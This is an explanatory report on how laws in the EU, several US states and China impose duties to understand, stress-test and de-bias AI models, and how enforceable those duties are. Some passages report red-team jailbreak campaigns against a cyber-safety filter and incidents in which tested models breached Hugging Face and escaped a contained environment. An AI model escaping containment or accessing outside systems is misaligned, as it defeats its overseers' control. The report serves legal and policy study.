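# Legal duties on AI developers to understand and stress-test models and remove dataset bias: how they are measured and enforced

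## What the duties are and where they are law

Artificial intelligence (AI) models screen job applications, score borrowers and answer questions from the public, and lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have begun to regulate the companies that build them. Three demands recur in the statutes and proposals: companies should understand how their models work, stress-test them, and find and remove dataset bias. Stress-testing means deliberately trying to make a model fail under hard, rare or hostile conditions. Dataset bias is a systematic gap between the data and the population or standard it should represent, which disadvantages some group.

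A duty such as "developers shall understand their models" is easier to write into law than to enforce. To be enforceable, it needs definite content, a measure that tracks its aim, access to the evidence for someone outside the company, and a penalty that deters and survives in court. How hard these four conditions are to meet depends a good deal on how models are made.

### How a model gets its behaviour

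A programmer writes the rules that ordinary software follows. If a bank's software declines everyone with an income under €20,000, some line of code contains that rule and an inspector can find it. A machine-learning model has no such line, because its developer writes a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a procedure for adjusting them. The developer is the company that trains the model or substantially modifies one that someone else trained; the EU term is "provider". Large models have billions of weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, describes them as scaling the signals that pass through the network from input to output.

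Training starts from random weights. The procedure takes an example from the data, compares the model's output with the right answer, and scores the error. For a credit model, the example is an old loan application and the answer is whether the borrower repaid. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the answer is the next token, which is a word or part of one. If a model with weights $\theta$ gave the true next token $x$ a probability $p_\theta(x)$, the error or "loss" is $L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x)$, which is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and large when it is near zero. The procedure uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to shrink the loss, then moves them all a small step that way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It repeats this on up to trillions of tokens. Developers then usually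 train the model further on worked examples and on ratings of its answers, which teaches it to follow instructions.

A model's behaviour is encoded in its weights, which nobody designed to be readable, rather than in written rules about loans or weapons. Even if a developer published all of its code and weights, a reader would still not know whether the model turns down more women than men for loans, or how it responds to a request for a nerve agent.

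Training data matter so much because a model tends to pick up whatever regularities they contain, wanted or not, since copying them lowers the loss. Developers cannot read a model's behavior from its weights, and they cannot make up for this by trying every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of only twenty tokens, so any test covers a tiny sample of them.

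### The three duties in practice

A firm might train a hiring tool on its own past decisions. If it mostly hired men as engineers, a model that scores CVs by their similarity to those of past hires can learn to mark down whatever distinguishes women's CVs. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data does not fix this, because other details, such as a women's college or a gap for maternity leave, indicate it. A duty to remove dataset bias would require the developer to look for the imbalance and correct it, for instance by adding examples of underrepresented applicants or giving existing ones more weight in training.

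The duty to understand a model comes up when a lender rejects someone because of a credit model's score and that person asks why. In a modest sense of "understand", someone should be able to name the facts that drove the score and say whether the same facts would lead to another applicant's rejection. A more ambitious sense would require the developer to explain what the network computes internally. Legislators have rarely specified which sense they mean.

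Developers often stress-test chatbots through red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers. Before release, the developer's staff or outsiders it hires might try to get instructions for a weapon from the model by asking in another language, putting the request in a story, or splitting it into many innocent-looking questions. The duty is to run such tests before and after release and to fix the problems found.

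### The law in December 2026

Nobody has enacted these duties as a set, but legislators and standard-setters have included parts of them in a dozen provisions, which bind different companies from different dates.

| Duty | Law | Whom it binds | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine data for bias | EU AI Act, Article 10 | Developers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Make output interpretable | EU AI Act, Article 13 | Same | Same |
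| Make systems robust | EU AI Act, Article 15 | Same | Same |
| Document the model, summarise training data | EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Test adversarially | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Same as Article 53 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |
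| Describe training data | California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | 1 January 2026 |
| Document decision tools | Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers, with separate duties for deployers | 1 January 2027 |
| Obtain a bias audit | New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
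| The same, with a yearly outside audit | Illinois frontier law | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 |
| Check training data and test outputs | China's generative AI standard | Providers of services to the public | 1 November 2025 |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A high-risk system is intended for use in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring, credit or policing, or as part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many tasks and be built into many products.

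Article 10 contains the data duty, which applies only to high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording. Developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" any they find. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article does not cover a general chatbot that is not intended for a listed use. It is less clear how far the duty applies when a hiring-software company buys a general-purpose model and builds on it, because the company may never see the data used to train that model.

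Article 13 is the closest the Act comes to a duty to understand AI systems, but it is the customer who is meant to understand them. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their own work, such as an employer screening applicants) to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state how accurate the system was in testing and which known circumstances could change that accuracy. They need to cover technical means of explaining an output only "where applicable". On a natural reading, a developer could satisfy much of Article 13 by writing a good manual, while understanding very little about its model's weights.

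Article 15 requires the same developers to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their systems must cope with faults in their surroundings and resist attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs crafted to cause mistakes. Article 9 requires developers to test their systems before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. The Act gives no figures for those thresholds and requires only that they suit the system's purpose.

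Article 53 covers general-purpose models. Their developers must keep technical documentation, including the training process and test results, and give it to the authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content using an official template. Developers who release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model is classed as a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

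Article 55, which applies to that last category, contains the Act's clearest stress-testing duty. Developers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and mitigate the systemic risks they identify. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR (Kodama and Chen, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

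The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 10, 13 and 15. Their start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards, which are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into criteria a company can measure itself against. The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which allows developers to process sensitive personal data to look for bias but, as Orrick points out, does not require anyone to do so.

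The transition rules also exempt high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a screening tool for private employers that goes on sale in November 2027 and then stays as it is may never have to meet Article 10.

The duties for general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55 were not delayed and have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply.

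### The United States

As of June 2026, when CSIS completed its comparison, Congress had passed no general law on frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models), but states had passed their own laws.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how they assess and reduce severe risks. Kodama and Chen stress that the commitments in it are legally binding, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Severe risks, which do not include biased lending, are those of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction,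 autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model's escape from control.

AB 2013, another California statute with the same start date, has no size threshold. Developers who offer generative AI to Californians must post a description of their training data under twelve headings, but the law does not require them to change the data.

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced a broader 2024 act before that act took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new statute drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The statute covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about individuals in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. From 1 January 2027, developers must give documentation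 to the deployers of those tools. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay the start.

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies, not developers. They may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has compared its results by sex and race within the past year and a summary of the audit has been published.

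Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State's RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed an amendment setting its final version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment brought some key definitions into line with California's and gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. Davis Polk describes the same two tiers as in California, with the heaviest duties on large developers. Kodama and Chen note that New York requires a more detailed framework than California and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, while California allows 15 days.

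Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law uses California's thresholds of $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts fine-tuning and later reinforcement learning towards the total. From 1 January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. The safety framework and a yearly independent audit wait until 1 January 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the audit as the step that California and New York did not take. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, which is not the same as testing the model. (Levi and colleagues also give New York a $100 million floor on computing cost and a casualty threshold of 100 people. Those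 figures may come from the text before the March amendment.)

The American compute thresholds are ten times the European one, so a model that took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train is presumptively a systemic risk in the EU but falls outside all three state frontier laws. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and as training methods improve, less compute is needed to reach a given level of ability. The Commission can respond by designating a model as a systemic risk or by changing the threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026).

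At the federal level, however, an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS reports that the White House considered government review of the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme.

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to take steps against discrimination when they choose training data and design algorithms. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, gives the details and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but providers use it for the security assessment that many of them must pass before offering a service to the public. They have to check samples of their training data for unlawful and discriminatory content, among other things, and test the model with a bank of questions. Both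 checks have numerical pass marks, which none of the European or American provisions contain.

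## Duties of effort, of result and of disclosure

China's pass marks are more precise than the other provisions, and they also impose a duty of result rather than effort. A provider whose training data fall short fails the check, however hard it tried. Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, a developer who looks carefully for bias and takes sensible measures against it may comply even if its dataset is still biased.

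French law and the systems that follow it have long distinguished an obligation of result, which requires someone to reach an outcome, from an obligation of means, which requires only a proper effort. A haulier who agrees to deliver a crate has an obligation of result, while a surgeon must operate competently but doesn't have to achieve a cure. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, make the same distinction. As reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, they require a party with a duty of best efforts to do what "a reasonable person of the same kind" would do in the same circumstances.

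The difference between a duty of result and a duty of effort matters most when somebody has to prove a breach. A customer whose crate never arrives needs to show only that, and the haulier must then provide an excuse. When a patient dies, the family has to show what the surgeon should have done differently, so they need to find out what happened in the operating theatre. A duty of effort is therefore of little use to people who cannot get the evidence.

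The Principles also list factors for deciding which duty an unclear contract contains. According to UNILEX, these are the contract's wording, its price and other terms, the risk normally involved in reaching the result, and the other party's influence over performance. The last two explain a good deal about AI law. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a chatbot will withstand every attack, so no developer could comply with a law that required it. Employers can also affect whether a hiring tool is fair, because a tool that treated men and women alike in the developer's tests may stop doing so when an employer runs it on a different pool of applicants.

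A duty of disclosure requires a company to publish or hand over information, but not to change anything else. It is technically a duty of result, because the company either produces the required document or doesn't. But a developer can comply fully by accurately describing a bad dataset.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps, such as a particular filter on a chimney. Performance-based rules limit results, such as what comes out of the chimney. Management-based rules require the company to study its own hazards, write a plan for dealing with them and, often, follow the plan. A duty of effort can therefore mean taking steps chosen by the regulator or steps chosen by the company. They do not count disclosure as a separate strategy. Disclosure is the goal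 itself when legislators want the public to have the information, and a rudimentary management-based rule when they want managers to notice a problem while compiling the figures.

Performance-based rules suit cases where the regulator can easily measure the output, and technology-based rules suit industries whose firms are similar and whose methods change little. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based rules, because the company knows much more about its own hazards than the regulator does. Frontier AI seems to fit this case, because its methods change from one model to the next and the output that worries legislators is a catastrophe, which they want to prevent rather than measure afterward. A performance-based rule is feasible for hiring tools, because an auditor can count how often a tool selects men and women, although New York City requires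 only the count and sets no pass mark.

The main provisions sort roughly as follows.

| Provision | What the company must do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Look for bias in the data and take appropriate measures | Effort |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Make output interpretable and supply instructions | Result without a number; disclosure |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness | Result without a number |
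| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Document the model and summarise training data | Disclosure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test adversarially and mitigate systemic risks | Effort |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Disclosure; otherwise depends on the framework |
| California AB 2013 | Describe training data | Disclosure |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Give deployers documentation | Disclosure |
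| New York City Local Law 144 | Obtain a bias audit and publish a summary | Effort; disclosure |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Reach pass marks for data samples and test answers | Result with a number |

These labels are approximate. Article 10 also requires "sufficiently representative" data, which looks like a duty of result, but "sufficiently" leaves open how representative the data must be. New York State's and Illinois's frontier laws fall in the same category as SB 53. Colorado moved from a duty of effort to one of disclosure when it dropped its 2024 act's duty of reasonable care.

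### Four conditions and the objections to them

The four conditions of enforceability (definite content, a measure that reflects the duty's aim, outside access and an effective penalty) apply to duties of effort, result and disclosure alike. Content is definite enough when compliance can be told apart from breach. The conditions are a way to organize the analysis. No statute lays them down as a test, and each is open to a serious objection.

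A statute can state a duty vaguely as long as courts can fill it in later. This largely answers the argument that a duty needs definite content, since courts apply standards like "reasonable care" every day. Trans-Lex's *Best efforts undertakings* notes that best-efforts clauses are frequent in international contracts, sometimes because the parties are unsure that the main obligation is achievable. UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* lists ten decisions under the UNIDROIT article on the subject.

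Courts decide what care is "reasonable" mostly by comparing the defendant with others in the same trade. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so each would be compared with the few others. If they all test poorly, courts are more likely to find poor testing reasonable. Judges can find a whole trade careless, as an American appeals court did in 1932 with tugboats that carried no working radios, but they need some confidence that they know better than the trade. California's SB 53 says that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but in the copy at AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), those words appear in the act's opening findings, which are not binding.

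The history of food safety complicates the demand for a measure that tracks the aim. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, and laboratory results could arrive after the meat had shipped. From the late 1990s regulators instead required each plant to identify where contamination could get in, set its own limits at those points and keep records. When the agriculture department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly all of them involving an incomplete analysis of hazards. Yet Coglianese and Lazer report that salmonella in meat fell by 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and that illness from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. They caution that these figures do not control for other causes.

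So management-based rules may do some good even where companies follow them badly. But the department could see the improvement only because it was also counting salmonella, and nobody has an equivalent count for the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. Without one, a regulator cannot easily tell a useful plan from paperwork. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* is favorable to SB 53 but warns that its reporting may become "a mere administrative formality".

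Regulators in most fields observe very little directly and rely on companies' own records, backed by penalties for falsifying them and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 works similarly. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes but must keep the full version for five years. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that this leaves enforcement to media reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. These channels are better than nothing, but they work worst for the hazards that matter most. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company can safely leave a hazard out of its records if only the company has the expertise to find it.

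Penalties may be unnecessary when companies benefit from fixing the problems they find. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but does not require them to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Cutting waste often saves money, so firms had a reason to act once they had identified ways to do it. Similarly, an AI company has a strong incentive to fix a chatbot that insults its customers. It has much less reason to delay a profitable release because of a small chance of disaster, so the size of the penalty matters there. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) suggests that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation may be trivial for the companies the law covers.

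Duties of result can also fail in court. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the agriculture department had exceeded its powers in setting salmonella limits for a beef processor, because the limits partly measured bacteria already on the meat when it reached the plant. A legislature could have avoided the problem with a clearer statute. But a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model could similarly object that a limit on bias partly measures bias already in the model.

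### Whether effort can be measured

Hours, staff, computing power and money are all countable, which makes them attractive where results are not.

Hours of red teaming are perhaps the most obvious candidate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding model, describes two campaigns against a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests. In one, testers spent 1,375 hours and found six universal jailbreaks, here meaning attacks that worked on all six sample requests. That is about 230 hours for each. In the other, they spent 2,151 hours and found 132 cases that the filter should have blocked and did not. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. (The comparison is loose, since the institute used a different set of requests and allowed itself up to 200 tries at each; it succeeded on 78% of them.)

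OpenAI also observed that skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and found none. If a law required 3,000 hours of testing, a company could therefore comply most easily by hiring less skilled testers, and it would have no reason under that law to fix what they found.

Measuring effort by staff or computing power requires deciding which work counts as safety work. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do something harmful and also makes it a better product. A company can truthfully call this safety work, and so meet a quota by reclassifying work it was going to do anyway.

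The best-known proposal for a quota is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues (2024), which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper lists research problems that need the money, such as making models more robust and easier to interpret, but the list does not define which spending would count toward the one-third.

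OpenAI had already tried something similar voluntarily. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the work over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. According to Kahn, it was never clear how the company meant to spread the 20% over the four years.

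The wording was also weak because it covered only a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity grew tenfold, that amount would be 2% of the new total, so OpenAI could have kept the pledge while safety's share of its computing shrank every year.

A statutory quota could avoid some of this by defining the base and the period and letting an auditor read the usage logs. One reasonable argument for a quota is that it would bind competitors equally, so a company that spends heavily on safety would not fall behind one that spends nothing. Coglianese and Lazer also accept that checking expense and effort can be enough where a company would act on what it found but would not pay to look unless required to. It is also hard to spend a third of a research budget on safety without employing some people who care about it and will object when managers ignore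 them. Leike, for example, complained publicly about the shortage of computing power when he left.

Still, it is probably better to require a specific safeguard, whatever computing power it takes, than to require that a set share of computing power go to safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI introduced the monitoring after models it was testing breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An inspector can check whether a monitor is running and what it covers, which is much more informative than knowing that a fifth of the computing power was labelled as safety.

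### Rules a company writes for itself

SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.law), the safety framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, third-party assessment and the risks of using its models internally. The section sets no minimum standard for any of them. On a literal reading, a developer could meet the requirement on third-party assessment by promising to consult outside assessors whenever it sees fit.

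*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and then verifies what they say about it. Coglianese and Lazer make a similar argument for management-based rules. This approach becomes awkward when a company and an outsider disagree about what the company's own rule means.

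Within six weeks of California's new AI safety law taking effect, The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating it. In February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to classify severe risks. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required special safeguards against deception, sabotage and hidden capabilities for such a model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it was "confident" in its compliance and that the watchdog had misread the framework.

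OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

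It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its rule, which is a problem for the first condition. A company that has to comply with its own text has an interest in how people read it. In contract disputes, courts commonly read unclear standard terms against the party that drafted them, but SB 53's section on frameworks contains no such instruction. The section's good-faith exception covers false statements about compliance, not the duty to comply. So a developer that honestly misunderstood its framework might escape liability for saying it had complied, but under the statute's wording it would still be liable for failing to comply.

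OpenAI's reading also makes the second condition, long-range autonomy, the difficult one to assess. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. If nobody can measure this property well, an outsider has little hope of showing that the safeguards were due. The Midas Project argues that an earlier, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. This is suggestive, but it does not settle what OpenAI's framework meant by "long-range autonomy".

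The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a contained test environment. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*... (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards for internal use.

The Midas Project's September allegations concern a much clearer rule. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the legal requirement. Its central commitment, according to Forlini and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, was to assess each new model for cyber offence, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers.

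OpenAI again said it was confident that it was complying. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulatory requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so it cannot fill the whole gap.

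Anyone can see from a system card that the tiers are missing. OpenAI might have assigned them privately, in which case a court would have to decide whether the framework required their publication, but that is a narrow question a court could answer. The February dispute, by contrast, depended on the meaning of an ambiguous sentence and on safeguards inside the company. A self-written rule can evidently be definite enough to enforce if the company chooses to write it that way.

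Whether companies will keep doing so is doubtful. Coglianese and Lazer give an example of how binding plans can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that studying a problem will save it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study turns up something useful only to the public, which the regulator then forces the firm to do at a cost of $2 million. The expected value becomes

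$$0.1 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 - 0.1 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = -\$100{,}000,$$

and the firm would rather not look.

SB 53 requires a large developer to have a plan, but the plan can be thin. If one developer promises to monitor every internal session of its models, another promises to monitor "as appropriate", and both monitor 95% of sessions, the first is in breach and the second almost certainly is not. A developer can also weaken or drop a promise by amending its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirement as little more than a duty to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

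Some pressures, however, push companies to commit to more than the law requires. The four risk categories in OpenAI's May framework match those in the EU's code of practice, which probably explains why the company went beyond California's requirements. Customers and journalists also read these frameworks. Companies may even prefer firmer rules if their rivals have to follow them. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted the state to strengthen SB 53. In November the state instead announced a suit alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

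Legislators could give developers less reason to be vague by setting minimum content for every framework, though this would reduce flexibility. They could also require approval in advance, as Canada does for fish processors' safety plans. The United States does not, apparently because its food regulator lacks the staff. Massachusetts instead keeps firms' toxic-chemical plans confidential and does not bind firms to them, which removes most of the reason to leave out detail, but a state-authorised planner must certify that each plan is adequate. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in SB 53 frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

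## Disclosing training data and test results

California and the EU already require developers to publish some information about their training data. The main dispute here is also about the level of detail, and how much is enough depends on who will use the information.

The public, customers, regulators and auditors need different information about an AI system. With a hiring tool that runs on a language model, a rejected applicant may want to know whether the tool was trained on data about people like her. The employer using the tool needs to know how accurate it is for the jobs the employer fills and where it tends to go wrong. A regulator needs more information than either of them because it has to decide whether the developer broke the law, and it can keep what it receives confidential. An auditor has to repeat the developer's measurements, so a description of the data is of little use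 without the data itself.

The law gives these four audiences different amounts of information. The public gets the disclosures under AB 2013 and the EU's training summary. Customers get the instructions required by Article 13, Colorado's documentation and part of what Article 53 requires. Regulators can request the full Article 53 file, and Article 74 of the AI Act will also let them see the datasets for high-risk systems. Auditors get the least, since even Illinois's yearly audit does not have to cover training data.

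Test results reach different people. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, when it releases a new frontier model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. In New York City, employers must publish the rates at which a hiring tool selects each group. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, test results go to the authorities, not the public. (How much a published test result proves is a separate problem, since the developer usually chose the test.)

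### From datasheets to statute

Researchers proposed most of these disclosures before legislators did. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues noted that electronic components come with a sheet describing their characteristics, but datasets usually had no equivalent. They wrote questions for a dataset's creators to answer about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what people should not use it for. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state a model's purpose and report its test results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. Others proposed a "nutrition label" for datasets, a comparison that became popular with policymakers.

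Datasheets were voluntary and meant for specialists choosing a dataset. An engineer who learned from a datasheet that a set of face photographs contained few older people could pick another set. AB 2013 requires summaries meant for consumers, and one summary may cover all the data used to develop a service.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill through the California legislature. One committee wanted Californians to be able to make informed purchases, and another hoped that disclosure would reduce bias and false answers and ease disputes over privacy and copyright. The California Labor Federation supported the bill because employers might use AI to hire and evaluate workers. Industry groups objected to vague definitions and to the exposure of trade secrets. Legislators responded by replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level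 summary", allowing general ranges for the number of data points, and limiting the law to generative AI. These changes reduced the information the bill required, even as the list of its goals grew. Because the law covers only generative AI, a conventional model that only scores job applicants probably falls outside it, although such models were part of what worried the Federation.

### What California and the EU require

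The summary must address at least twelve topics. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the list from a court order. Five topics cover the datasets' contents: the types of data point, how many there are, and whether the data include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information. Four cover origin and timing: the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, when the data were collected and when they were first used. The other three are how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic (program-generated) data.

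None of the twelve items is about bias. A developer does not have to state whether its data represent any population, or whether it checked. Someone might infer a problem if, for instance, nearly all the text came from American websites, but only if the developer names its sources.

The duty covers systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones. A developer must update the summary when it substantially modifies a system, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification. Systems solely for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence are exempt.

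The EU's requirement is more standardised. Article 53 requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, and the Commission published a template for it in July 2025. The developer first identifies itself and the model, then gives the size of the data for each medium as a band. The bands for text are below 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion (a ten-thousandfold range), and above 10 trillion. The developer then describes its sources by type: public datasets (naming the large ones individually), licensed and other private datasets, web pages it scraped, user data, and synthetic data. Finally, it explains how it respected copyright holders' refusals and removed illegal content.

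For scraped pages, the developer must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them, which is much more specific than anything AB 2013 requires. A newspaper can check the list to see whether the developer took a lot from its site, but an illustrator with a small website probably can't learn whether hers was used, because it is likely to be among the other 90%. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, a study of forty legal and policy documents, calls the published summary the only routine source of information for rightsholders, who cannot inspect the data themselves, but objects that its level of detail suits regulators better than the people who would act on it.

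### What companies have published

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted summaries under AB 2013. Shen and colleagues quote OpenAI's and Google's summaries and describe Anthropic's, and Popular AI adds some details about OpenAI's. The summaries vary a good deal in how directly they address the topics in the statute.

| Topic in AB 2013 | What the company published | How far it answers |
|---|---|---|
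| Sources or owners | OpenAI: public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers | Types of source, without owners |
| Intellectual property | Google: datasets "may include or reference" protected material | The statute requires "whether", and "may" leaves that open |
| Personal information | OpenAI: it takes steps to reduce the amount | By implication |
| Personal and consumer information | Google: some datasets include one "and/or" the other | Nearly, but it merges two topics |
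| Period of collection | OpenAI: since around 2018 | A rough start date |
| Synthetic data | OpenAI: it uses some | Yes |
| Acquisition and cleaning | Anthropic: some detail on its methods for both | More fully than OpenAI or Google |

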